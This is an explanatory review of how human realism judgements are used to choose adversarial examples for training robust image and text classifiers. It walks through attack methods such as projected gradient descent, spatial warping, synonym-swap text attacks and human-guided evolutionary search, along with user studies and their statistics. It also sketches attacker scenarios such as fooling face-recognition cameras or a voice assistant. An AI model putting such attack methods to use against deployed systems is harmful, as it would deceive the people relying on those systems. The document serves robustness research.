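# Human judgements of realism as a guide to choosing adversarial examples

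## What a realism judgement is and how it is collected

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too faint to see, which a classifier labels as something absurd, but the term also covers reworded film reviews, disguised faces and spam. A common response is adversarial training, in which developers search for such inputs against the model they want to protect (the target model), train the model on them, and usually repeat the process for many rounds.

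An unconstrained search for adversarial examples will readily return pixel noise or incoherent text that no person would take for a photograph or a review. One way to select inputs is to ask people whether they look real and use the answers to decide which examples to keep, search for or train on. Researchers disagree about this approach. Some want people to do the choosing, some would use automated scores that people calibrate and check, and some think that appearance is the wrong thing to judge. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what a realism judgement measures, which varies a good deal with the question and the conditions under which people answer it.

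### Where realism enters adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname*{average}_{(x,y)\text{ from }\mathcal{D}}\;\Bigl(\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr)$$

In the formula, x is an input such as a photograph and y is its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution D. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which means finding the change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which means adjusting the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, developers approximate the inner problem for each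 training example and then take an ordinary training step on the altered input.

Appearance comes in through S, the set of changes that the attacker may make. Without such a limit the attacker could swap a cat for a dog and claim a success when the model no longer answers "cat". Mądry and colleagues chose S to capture perceptual similarity between images, and settled on a simple version in which no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. Their search method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and then pulls the result back into the allowed set:

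$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))\right)$$

Π projects the result back into the allowed set, and α is the step size. The hard constraint on the search is a distance that stands in for realism, and nobody looks at the pictures. The researchers described this gap fairly when they called richer notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future work.

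A penalty works differently. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, moved pixels around instead of recolouring them, a method they called stAdv. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel produces a large pixel-by-pixel distance although it looks the same to a person, so a limit on that distance made no sense for them. They had the search minimise a sum instead:

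$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(x,f) + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{flow}(f)$$

The field f records how far each pixel moves. The first term falls as the target model approaches the wrong answer the attacker wants. The second grows when neighbouring pixels move in different directions, which makes an image look torn or rippled. The weight τ (0.05 in the main experiments) sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. The second term discourages distortion but doesn't rule it out, so the search can still end on an ugly image if nothing milder fools the model.

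Another option is to run the search and then discard the unrealistic results. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) altered the internal variables of StyleGAN, an image generator. Their examples were "unrestricted", meaning they did not have to stay within a small measured distance of an original input. To remove unrealistic images before training on them, the researchers kept only those that fooled the target model within ten steps of the search. The step count is an automated score that stands in for realism. They also had people judge the images, but did not use those ratings in the filter.

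### Four qualities that are easy to confuse

"Looks real" can mean several things. Suppose a reader compares each altered version of a film review with the original at a glance. The original, invented for this example, is "I would not see this film again" and is labelled "negative".

| Altered version | What fails | Why the rest holds |
|---|---|---|
| "I would now see this film again." | Label validity: people no longer give it the label "negative" | It is ordinary English, people do write it, and a quick reader misses the one changed letter |
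| "I would not sees this film again." | Realism: it looks as if a program has tampered with it | It is still negative, the extra letter is easy to skim over, and learners of English do make this mistake in real reviews |
| "I would not watch this movie again." | Imperceptibility: anyone comparing the two sees the change | It is still negative, natural, and a thing people write every day |
| The original sentence, with a Cyrillic letter in place of one "e" | Likelihood of occurring in use: hardly any reviewer would type it | It looks identical to the original, so it reads as genuine and negative |

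This separation depends on the reader only glancing at the text. A reader with a minute and a reason to look would also notice the "w" in "now" and the "s" in "sees", so those versions would fail on imperceptibility too. A change that nobody could detect under any conditions would have the same realism and label as the original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out more generally that whether an image is indistinguishable from its original depends on how much time observers have and whether they are motivated to find a difference.

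In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observed that two different strings of words can always be told apart, so text researchers need tests other than indistinguishability. They proposed limits on meaning, grammar, character overlap and "non-suspicion", which requires that a text appear unmodified. Their examples came from TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms. It had turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which is still praise but which few people would write. In another review it turned a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike", which changed the meaning as well.

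Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used the words validity and naturalness for what the table lists as label validity and realism. They wanted both from an attack on any system whose output people read. A hateful message that no longer reads as hateful fails its purpose, and a phishing email in odd English arouses suspicion. Label validity is narrower than preserved meaning, though people often treat them as the same. Morris and colleagues gave the example of a task that sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

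An image can keep its label even when it is visibly altered. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people were asked to name the class of photographs overlaid with geometric masks. The photographs came from ten easily distinguished classes, and there was no time limit. Average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty. Six is a very small sample, but the result is hardly surprising with such distinct classes. It supports the claim that the images kept their labels, but it doesn't show whether people would take them for ordinary photographs.

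Unlike the others, likelihood of occurring in use cannot be judged from the input alone, because it depends on where the model will work and who sends it inputs. In a passage of the Gilmer paper that sets out his own view, Ian Goodfellow argued that researchers should approximate deployment conditions, including how often an attacker is present. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defended image classifier is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using a specified method account for at least 7.1% of use. A rater (a person who judges inputs, whether a crowd worker, a specialist or a user) cannot tell from the altered images what share of use comes from such attackers.

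### What the attacker has to get away with

Which of these qualities matters depends on the attack. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by whether they choose their own starting input and by what a human must still see, or must not notice, in the result.

The most restrictive class is the indistinguishable perturbation, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that a human cannot detect. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make such changes and could not find a compelling one. In a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker also starts from a given input but may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the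 viewers are on the pirate's side and only want to see the fight.

An attacker making a non-suspicious input has no set starting point and can build anything that would appear to a human to be a real input. Gilmer and colleagues imagined audio that makes a home voice assistant unlock a door without arousing the suspicion of the owner, who is in the room. They also imagined a group of people banned from a site who need to get one member past face-recognition cameras. The guards do not know the banned faces but watch for anything odd, so a disguise has to look like a real person and leave the face mostly uncovered.

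Content-constrained attackers only need to preserve a payload, so spam must still advertise and malware must still run. Unconstrained attackers don't have this requirement. For example, a thief alone with a stolen phone can show its face-unlock camera any object that unlocks it.

A realism judgement fits the non-suspicious class, where the rater stands in for the guard or the owner of the voice assistant. For the boxing match, it would make more sense to ask whether the fight is still watchable, and for an indistinguishable perturbation, whether two pictures are the same. For the stolen phone, there is nothing to ask a rater. Even within the non-suspicious class, suspicion depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues pointed out that a sentence may pass in a small child's homework but look suspicious in an academic paper. A rater who sees only the sentence has to guess the setting, and raters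 may guess differently.

### Four ways of asking

Researchers sometimes show an altered input beside its original and ask which looks more realistic. If raters can't tell the two apart, they pick the altered one half the time, which provides a natural baseline. This format also controls for differences in how suspicious raters are, since every rater must choose exactly one of the pair. But it only measures realism relative to the original, so a faithful alteration of a photograph that already looked fake will score close to 50%. Raters may also choose a picture because it is smoother or prettier.

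Showing raters a single input and asking "real or fake?" is closer to what a moderator or a guard does, but the results depend on how inclined each rater is to answer "real". A rater who answers "real" every time gives every attack a perfect score, so the score is of little use unless the researchers mix in genuine inputs and report how people judged those.

Rating scales record degree, which is useful for setting a cut-off, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, judges rated the grammar of shuffled original and altered sentences from 1 to 5. They separately assigned each sentence a label, and then said whether the altered version was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to its source. Morris and colleagues objected to asking about similarity because two sentences that differ by a word or two can seem similar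 while meaning different things. They preferred to ask judges how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the changes preserve the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 ("Agree") as the pass mark. Neither the similarity question nor the meaning question measures realism. The grammar rating comes closer, but many real reviews contain bad grammar.

Asking people to mark what someone altered gets at the cause of their suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues built a questionnaire that combines this with the other formats, and its order is worth following:

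1. Raters saw one text at a time, five altered and five original, with no text appearing in two versions. They gave its sentiment, judged its grammar, rated its clarity from 1 to 4, and said whether it was written by a human or computer-altered. Only those who answered "computer-altered" then marked the words they suspected.
2. They saw four new altered texts, learned exactly how many words had changed, and had to mark that many.
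3. They saw the same four beside their originals, and judged whether the changes had introduced grammatical errors and kept the meaning.

Raters compare the texts with the originals last, so that seeing the originals cannot influence their earlier answers. The two marking tasks measure different things, because a rater who suspects nothing will mark nothing when free to choose the number of marks, but has to act on a hunch when the number is fixed. Some of those marks will be correct by chance, more often in short texts than in long ones.

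### What time limits and instructions change

The most careful treatment of viewing time comes from research on image generators rather than adversarial attacks. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced two protocols for measuring how real generated pictures look. Both were run on the same generators, so comparing the results shows how viewing time affects people's judgements.

In the timed protocol, a countdown precedes each picture. The exposure starts at 500 milliseconds and can vary between 100 and 1,000. Four distorted noise images follow the picture, each for 30 milliseconds, so that the rater can't keep processing the afterimage. The rater says real or fake and learns at once whether the answer was right. The exposure gets shorter after consistently correct answers and longer after errors, a procedure psychologists call a staircase. Each rater judges three blocks of 150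 pictures. The score is the exposure at which the rater settles, averaged over the blocks, and it estimates how long a person needs to tell the generator's pictures from photographs.

In the untimed protocol, people judge 50 real and 50 generated pictures, and the score is the share they get wrong. It took ten minutes per rater instead of an hour and, with 30 raters, cost about $60 per generator instead of $360.

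In the timed test on small pictures of faces, viewers needed 439.3 milliseconds to spot fakes from the best generator (StyleGAN, restricted to its more typical outputs) and 363.7 for the next best, ProGAN. Two weaker generators, BEGAN and WGAN-GP, both scored about 100 milliseconds, the test's minimum, so the test could not separate them. With no time limit, the order was the same but the two weaker generators could be separated. The error rates were 50.7% for StyleGAN, 40.3% for ProGAN, 10.0% for BEGAN and 3.8% for WGAN-GP. A statement that people "could not tell" is therefore incomplete without a duration, because a picture that passes at 300 milliseconds may be an obvious fake at a full second.

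The 50.7% is an average of two error rates. Raters called 62.2% of the generated faces real and 39.3% of the real faces fake. They therefore accepted 60.7% of the real photographs, almost the same share as for the generated faces, which shows that they could hardly distinguish the two groups. Without the rate for real photographs, the 62.2% could be misread as showing that the generated faces were better than chance at passing for real, or that they failed badly, if the reader assumed real photographs would score near 100%.

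The instructions raters receive matter as much as the time limit. Zhou and colleagues told raters that exactly half the pictures were fake, reasoning that workers would otherwise learn this from each other on forums and judge differently as the news spread. They admitted only people who had correctly sorted at least 65% of both the real and the fake pictures in a qualifying test, and they paid a bonus of two cents per correct answer. These conditions produce raters who are motivated to spot fakes, which is sensible for comparing generators but probably a harsher test than a picture would face from somebody scrolling past it.

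The instructions in text studies can also prime raters. Dyrmishi and colleagues kept the phrase "adversarial examples" out of their questionnaire and gave no hint that the attacks used synonyms. But they explained that a computer-altered text is one in which a program has replaced some words with others, and a rater who has read that will look for replaced words. They probably could not have asked the question without some such explanation. Later guidance for such studies, including the *SCOOTER* (2025) framework for unrestricted examples, calls for task descriptions that avoid priming the rater.

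Some studies still use short exposures. For *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), researchers in Singapore sat participants in front of the same large monitor, showed each picture for 2 seconds, and allowed 10 seconds to score its artefacts from 1 to 5. Each participant saw 25 originals and 25 altered pictures from each of three attacks. Participants were rating visible damage, which is closer to imperceptibility than to realism, and they found the new attack less noticeable than the other two. A study like this can rank attacks, but it can't show whether the best of them would still be hard to notice if people looked for longer.

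### Two user studies, worked through

Xiao and colleagues altered 600 photographs with stAdv and tested them on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. In each trial, a worker saw an altered picture beside its original for 2 seconds. After the pictures disappeared, the worker had unlimited time to choose the more visually realistic one. Each worker could do at most 50 trials. The 93 workers gave 2,740 answers, roughly five for each pair, and chose the altered picture 47.01% of the time, give or take 1.96 percentage points.

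Fifty per cent would mean that workers were only guessing. If a worker either spotted the altered picture or guessed, 47% implies that workers spotted it in about 6% of trials. The stated margin is close to the 1.87 points that a standard 95% interval gives for 2,740 independent answers, and read that way it excludes 50%. The same workers and pictures recur, so the answers were not fully independent and the true margin is probably a little wider. Xiao and colleagues called their examples almost indistinguishable from natural images, and the result supports the word "almost". The finding applies to a 2-second look, and it is an average, which would be the same if every picture were very slightly off or if a few dozen were obviously wrong and the rest perfect.

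Poursaeed and colleagues asked two separate questions. The first was whether people would give the adversarial pictures their intended labels. Three workers named the scene or object in each of 4,800 pictures, and the majority vote matched the intended label 99.2% of the time. Half of the pictures came from changes to the generator's "noise" variables, which affect fine detail, and 99.7% of these matched. The other half came from changes to its "style" variables, which can recolour a room or add and remove furniture, and 98.7% of these matched.

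Workers then judged whether each picture was real or fake. They called 74.3% of the noise pictures and 70.8% of the style pictures real. The right comparison is with unattacked pictures from the same generator, which workers called real 74.7% of the time, rather than with 100% or 50%. The noise attack therefore lowered the share called real by 0.4 percentage points, and the style attack lowered it by 3.9. With 2,400 pictures in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of two points, so the noise attack has no detectable effect on apparent realism, while the style attack has a small effect that is probably genuine.

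That baseline isolates the effect of the attack, but it doesn't show how the pictures compare with photographs. Poursaeed and colleagues included 2,400 real photographs in the test but did not report how often workers called them real. If the rate was 76%, the adversarial pictures were nearly as convincing as photographs. If it was 95%, the generator's pictures were already noticeably fake before the attack, and the attack did not make them much worse. The missing rate can't safely be guessed, because raters in one of Zhou and colleagues' tests judged only 60.7% of the real faces to be real.

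### From judging a finished attack to steering training

In both studies people delivered their verdict after the researchers had built the attack, and no answer changed which pictures the attack produced or which ones any model trained on. This is the usual arrangement. When Dyrmishi and colleagues went through earlier work on text attacks, they found that researchers who consulted people at all did so to evaluate the attack they were introducing, rarely with another one for comparison. A good score then supports the claim that an attack is worth worrying about. Whether the same judgements would make a better training set is a different question, and answering it requires putting them somewhere in the training loop. There are several places where they could go:

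- In the allowed set S, before the search begins. Morris and colleagues ran surveys to find how similar two texts had to be, by automated measures, before people agreed that the meaning had survived, and then enforced those limits at every step of a search.
- In the penalty weight τ, which developers could raise until raters stop picking out the altered inputs.
- During the search, with people choosing among candidates as they appear.
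- Between the search and the training step, where raters could do the job that Poursaeed and colleagues gave to a ten-step limit.
- In the label, which developers could correct or discard when raters no longer agree with it.
- In the loss, by giving an example more weight the more raters accept it as real.
- In an automated score fitted to people's answers, which then does the judging on a scale that people could not manage.
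- Between rounds, as a signal to stop or to change the attack. Zhou and colleagues took such readings while StyleGAN was learning to draw faces, and the error rate climbed from 29.5% to 45.9% to 50.3%, though they used it only to track progress.

The limit, the penalty weight and the signal between rounds require only averages, which a study like the one on stAdv can supply. Choosing, filtering, relabelling and weighting require a verdict on each input, which is much harder to get. With five answers per pair, a developer who discarded every altered picture that got one vote or none would lose about 19% of the flawless ones by chance alone.

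## The view that people should choose examples during the search

The strongest argument for involving people during the search is that picking the best of several candidates is usually easier than judging a single input. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) made this argument for images in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*.

Most attacks of that period measured the change to an image with a norm, a formula that reduces the difference between two images to one number. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels, L1 adds up all the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any pixel. Salamati and colleagues objected that none of these matches what people see. In one of their runs, the search changed the pixels of a stop sign by only 4% on average, which caused the classifier to label it "No entry" but also left the sign visibly fuzzy.

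Their colour experiments illustrate this more clearly. The search could multiply the red, green and blue channels of a picture by separate factors between 0 (black) and 1 (unchanged), and the automated version measured the total change as 3 minus the sum of the factors. To use invented numbers, factors of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 give a change of 0.9, and so do factors of 1, 1 and 0.1. The first picture looks as if it was taken at dusk. The second has lost nearly all its blue, so everything white in it turns bright yellow. Most people would say the first is closer to the original, but few could put a useful number on how much closer. People's judgements can therefore directly guide a search that only needs to know which candidates are best, but not one that needs a distance for every candidate.

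### One round of the search

Salamati and colleagues found such a search in the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), an older optimisation method that draws random candidates, keeps the best and draws the next batch near them. It works on a "black box", meaning that the attacker sees only the label that the target model returns for each input. Each candidate is a random draw around a centre:

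$$x_i = \mu + \gamma z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad i = 1,\dots,L$$

Here μ is the centre, γ sets how far the draws spread, and the matrix C sets the directions in which they spread most. A round with a person in it goes as follows:

1. The program draws L candidates and asks the target model to label each one.
2. It shows the original picture and all the candidates on one screen, but replaces any candidate that the target model still classifies like the original with a black square.
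3. The person picks the K visible candidates that look closest to the original, with no time limit.
4. The program moves the centre towards the picks, adjusts the spread, and draws a new batch. In the last round the person picks a single winner.

Because of the black squares, the person never has to think about the target model. Everything on view already fools it, so the only remaining question is about appearance. (The automated version gets the same effect by adding a huge constant to the distance of any candidate that fails to fool the model.) The centre then moves by this rule, in which the sum runs over the K picks:

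$$\mu^{\text{new}} = \mu + c_m \sum_{s=1}^{K} \omega_s\,(x_s - \mu)$$

The learning rate c_m is usually 1. If the weights ω are also all 1/K, the new centre is the average of the picks. Salamati and colleagues stressed that the person doesn't have to rank the picks, because only the set matters. This holds only with equal weights, since the general formula lets better-ranked candidates count for more.

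Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search is changing the colours of a traffic sign with L = 20 and K = 5, and that the current centre is 0.7 for each colour. Twelve of the 20 candidates fool the target model, so the person sees twelve tinted signs and eight black squares, and picks these five:

| Pick | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
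| Third | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| New centre (average) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

All five picks have more red than the old centre, and four have less green. The program therefore also stretches the spread in that direction, so the next batch will include more signs with more red and less green. If later rounds keep moving the centre the same way, γ grows and the search takes larger steps, but if the moves cancel out, γ shrinks.

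Three rounds were enough for the colour search because it adjusts only three numbers. The person looks at no more than 60 candidates and makes eleven picks (five, five and one). Changing the pixels of a small photograph individually means adjusting 1,024 numbers. Salamati and colleagues used 180 rounds for this, and in each round the person picked two of four candidates. At ten seconds a round, one picture takes half an hour.

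Even the three-round version is a lot of work at the scale of adversarial training. CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs they used, has 50,000 training pictures, so attacking each of them once would take 150,000 rounds of picking, and the usual training procedure attacks every picture again on each pass. The short search can also only find pictures under a uniform tint, so a model trained on them would mainly learn to cope with tints.

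The person also cannot reject the whole batch. If all twelve signs look fake, picking the five most realistic still guides the search, but it doesn't show that any of the five looks real. If exactly five candidates are visible, the person must pick all of them.

### How far people agreed

If one person steers the search, the result may depend on that person's eye. To check this, Salamati and colleagues recruited 20 students and researchers who did not know the purpose of the study. For each of ten pictures they ran three rounds with L = 20 and K = 5, kept the candidates from the last round that fooled the target model, and asked every participant to pick the five closest to the original. They measured the spread of the answers as

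$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{n_p n_e}\sum_{j=1}^{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p}\frac{\lVert h_{ij}-\bar h_j\rVert_1}{2}$$

where h_ij is a list with a 1 for every candidate that participant i picked for picture j and a 0 for the rest, and h̄_j is the average of these lists over all participants. The numbers of participants and pictures are n_p and n_e.

The result was 0.73. Because the lists contain only ones and zeros, this is the average number of picks, out of five, on which two randomly drawn participants differ. Leaving out draws of the same participant twice raises the average to 0.77, so two different participants shared more than four of their five picks on average. The difference between the participants' picks and the five candidates that the L1 norm ranks closest was 1.18 picks.

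How impressive this is depends on how many candidates were on the screen. Two people who each pick five of n candidates at random will share 25/n picks on average, so the number on which they differ by chance is

$$5-\frac{25}{n}=\frac{5(n-5)}{n}$$

Two people picking five candidates at random would differ by an average of 3.75 picks with 20 candidates, 2.5 with ten and 0.83 with six. Salamati and colleagues gave only the maximum number of candidates, 20, and the number shown depended on how many had fooled the target model. A difference of 0.77 is strong agreement if 20 were shown, but hardly better than guessing if only six were. The average difference of 1.18 in the comparison with the norm means that at least some pictures had seven or more candidates, because two sets of five drawn from six can differ by at most one pick.

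The same uncertainty weakens the case against norms. If participants could see all 20 candidates, the L1 norm matched nearly four of a typical participant's five picks, compared with 1.25 expected by chance, which would make it a decent substitute for a person. If they could see only seven, random picks would differ from a participant's by just 1.43 on average and the norm did little better, but the agreement among participants is then less impressive too. In both cases, replacing one person with another changes about 0.8 picks and replacing a person with the norm changes about 1.2, so people have a real but modest advantage. It might be larger with more varied candidates, since these came from the end of a guided search and probably looked alike.

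### Attacking networks with defences

Salamati and colleagues then attacked networks that had been through robust training to classify handwritten digits. The training aimed to keep the networks' answers the same under any change of up to ε to each pixel, where 1 is the difference between black and white. The researchers compared their evolutionary search with the fast gradient sign method, which in a single step changes the pixels by up to ε in the direction that raises the loss.

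| Limit ε in training | Success of the gradient attack, limited to ε | Success of the evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 46.7% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 46.7% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 73.3% |
| 0.15 | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.20 | 36.7% | 83.3% |

They concluded that norms alone do not sufficiently measure robustness and that defences should account for human perception. The percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 digits per network, but the gaps are too wide to be due to chance in a small sample.

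However, the evolutionary search could make changes of any size, whereas the gradient attack could not exceed ε. A single gradient step is also a weak attack even within that limit. When the researchers ran the evolutionary search on digits with the same settings and an automated L∞ score, the largest change to any pixel averaged between 51% and 66% of the full scale, depending on the digit. With a refinement step that pulled the results back towards the originals, the averages were between 14% and 37%. Training that covers changes of 2% was not meant to cover changes this large, so larger changes could explain most of the gap in the table.

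It is also doubtful that people chose the candidates in this experiment. Each of the three rounds required picking the closest 120 of 240 candidate digits, which is hard to imagine anyone doing by eye. Salamati and colleagues described the human part only as a requirement that a person could still classify the digit correctly, which checks whether the label is valid. The table is therefore good evidence that these networks misread digits that people can read, but it provides little evidence about whether human choice helps the search.

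The claim that human choice produces better-looking examples rests on the researchers' own impression. They compared results from the human-guided and L1-guided searches side by side and wrote that the human version looked "better", but they used no independent raters. The attack success rate can't show an advantage for human choice, because the automated colour search already fooled the target model on every picture they tried. The target networks were small even for 2019, and one classified only 72.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The researchers did not retrain any model on the examples and left the use of human preferences in defences to future work.

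### Feeding people's answers into retraining

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) did retrain their models in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. People gave their answers after each search rather than during it, but those answers determined which images the next model trained on.

Woods and colleagues started from networks that they had already made unusually robust. The changes that fool an ordinary network tend to look like faint static, and a person would nearly always say that the picture still shows the same thing. Fooling the robust networks took larger changes that resembled real features of another class, such as a cat's face emerging from a patch of shading. The researchers made these changes larger still, until the network was at least 50 percentage points more confident in the wrong class than in the next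 most likely one. A picture of a ship altered this much may really have become a picture of a truck. Ordinary adversarial training assumes that the original label still holds, but for these pictures a person had to check whether it did.

Annotators could answer that the class was unchanged, that they were unsure, or that the picture no longer showed the original class. Woods and colleagues added the "unchanged" pictures to the training set with their original labels and trained a new network from scratch.

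Two annotators judged 2,731 different CIFAR-10 pictures and marked 1,331 (49%) as unchanged. Both judged 106 of the pictures, and they agreed on 72 (68%). Woods and colleagues scored the networks by plotting accuracy against the size of the attack and measuring the area between this curve and the accuracy of a naive guesser. A larger area means that accuracy stays higher as attacks grow.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robustness area |
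|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone | 82.5% | 0.0129 |
| With 448 "unchanged" pictures | 82.7% | 0.0128 |
| With 1,331 "unchanged" pictures | 82.6% | 0.0133 |

The smaller set made no difference and the larger one improved robustness by about 3%. That gain, 0.0004, is probably not noise, since repeated runs of similar networks varied by about 0.0001, but it comes from a single network. Woods and colleagues found the result promising because the larger set increased the training data by only 2.7%. They did not train a CIFAR-10 network on a random selection of the altered pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the people's answers and how much from having more altered pictures.

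Woods and colleagues did include a random-selection control in a second experiment, on 247 chest X-rays, some of which show a lung nodule. An annotator marked 46 of 150 altered training images as unchanged. Adding those 46 raised the robustness area from 0.00057 to 0.00095, a factor of 1.7. Adding 46 of the 150 at random lowered it to 0.00049, a factor of 0.9. Woods and colleagues took this as proof that the annotations mattered, but warned that the factor of 1.7 might be inflated because they had only 48 test images.

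Of the 46 control images drawn at random from the 150, about 14 would be ones that the annotator had marked unchanged. The other 32 or so would have a class that had changed or was in doubt, and presumably still carried their old labels. The experiment therefore compares checked labels with a set in which up to two thirds may be wrong, so it is no surprise that the checked labels did better. The annotator selected images by whether their labels were still valid, and never had to say whether an image looked like a genuine X-ray. An image covered in strange blotches would go into the training set as long as the nodule was still there, while a lifelike image in which the nodule had vanished would stay out. The experiment leaves open whether selecting by realism would help.

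The annotators were two of the paper's authors, who worked in a department of electrical and computer engineering. Their background hardly matters for pictures of cats and trucks, but it matters more for chest X-rays, which Woods and colleagues described as notoriously difficult to read. Woods and colleagues also said that the approach's value depends on reliable annotators.

### When people write the examples

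People can have an even larger part in the search if they propose changes as well as judge them. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested whether this makes adversarial texts more natural (*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 2021). They asked 43 crowd workers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews, without changing the meaning or breaking the grammar. Workers could not add or delete words. After each edit, they saw the classifier's new verdict and its confidence, and the interface coloured each word by how strongly it influenced that verdict. Workers had to submit at least 15 edits per review.

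Workers first practised on three easier tasks. They fooled the classifier 80% of the time when they could write an adversarial review from scratch, and 86% when they could freely replace words in an existing review. The rate fell to 49% once they had to preserve the meaning and grammar, which shows that these constraints made the final task hard. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowd workers.

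Mozes and colleagues then ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews: TextFooler; GENETIC, which evolves combinations of substitutions; BAE, which uses a language model to fill in a blanked-out word; and SememePSO, which looks for words that share basic units of meaning. A separate group of raters scored sentiment and naturalness from 1 to 5.

| Source of the changes | Attack success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Average loss of naturalness, in points | Average queries to the target model |
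|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| GENETIC | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

The last two columns cover only successful examples that kept their sentiment. Among these, the human texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any algorithm. This does not show that they were equally natural, because the workers produced only about 48 such examples, roughly one each, and the margins of error were wide enough to allow for a substantial difference in either direction.

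The poor score on sentiment is more damaging to the view that people should choose examples during the search. Raters judged that more than four in ten of the workers' successful examples had lost their original sentiment, although the workers had been told to preserve it. Workers who watch the classifier's confidence fall with each edit probably drift towards words that really do make the review more positive. If so, someone trying to beat the model is a poor judge of whether the label still holds, and somebody else should check it.

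Two features of the design may have hurt the workers' results. For each successful review, Mozes and colleagues evaluated the first version that fooled the classifier, so the raters never saw any improvements a worker made after that. The rule against rephrasing also removed people's main advantage over a word-swapping program. The researchers suggested that replacing words one at a time may be an unrealistic constraint even for humans, and that attacks on whole phrases might produce more valid examples.

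One review in the study began by saying it "boggles the mind" how big stars could appear in one of the dullest movies the writer had ever seen. A worker changed "boggles" to "amazes" and "dullest" to "simplest", which fooled the classifier and lowered the naturalness score only from 4.5 to 4.3. SememePSO changed "dullest" to "deepest" and also scored 4.3. Raters still found that version very negative, probably because the rest of the review was clearly negative. GENETIC produced "cinema i ve always observed", which scored 1.5 and did not fool the classifier. A good algorithm and a careful person could reach the same quality, and a reader would have quickly rejected GENETIC's version.

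What people did offer was economy in queries. They needed about 11 per successful example, not counting those behind the word colours, against hundreds or thousands for the algorithms. An attacker who can only try a few inputs before someone notices would value this. A developer who owns the target model can query it cheaply and would care more about the workers' time, which averaged 111 minutes for four reviews. (The times varied enormously, so a few people who left the page open may have raised the average.)

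These results are stronger evidence against having people invent the changes than against having people choose among them. In the image search, a program proposes the changes, and a person only chooses among them and never sees the model's confidence. Mozes and colleagues did not test this approach on text, for example by letting workers choose among substitutions that SememePSO had already found to work.

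### Newer systems that ask people to choose

Recent work has taken steering by human choice further in image generation than in adversarial search. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026), Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues started from almost the same observation as Salamati and colleagues. Someone who wants a picture of the street where they grew up will eventually run out of words for correcting an image generator, but can still tell which of two pictures is closer to the memory. Their system, MultiBO, shows the person several new images in each round and uses their preferences to steer the next set. In tests that included ratings from 30 users, it came much closer to the intended image within a limited number of rounds. That task needs a person because the target exists only in the person's head. In an adversarial search the original picture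 is on file, so an automated distance measure can always be used instead, and human choice has to be better by enough to justify the labour.

Two other systems reduce that labour. In *Human-Guided Image Generation for Expanding Small-Scale Training Image Datasets* (2024), users only mark the generated pictures they don't want. A language model then repeatedly rewrites the prompt, and the program keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on objectives derived from the users' marks. One round of human feedback can guide many automated steps, whereas the search by Salamati and colleagues waits for a person's input at every step.

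*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) also examines label validity, but its system, HiL-TV, doesn't require people to look at every picture, as Woods and colleagues' annotators had to. HiL-TV uses a classifier to check whether synthetic test images for image-recognition systems are still valid, meaning roughly that a human expert could recognise and label them with confidence. People see only the cases the classifier can't resolve, and their answers improve it for the next batch.

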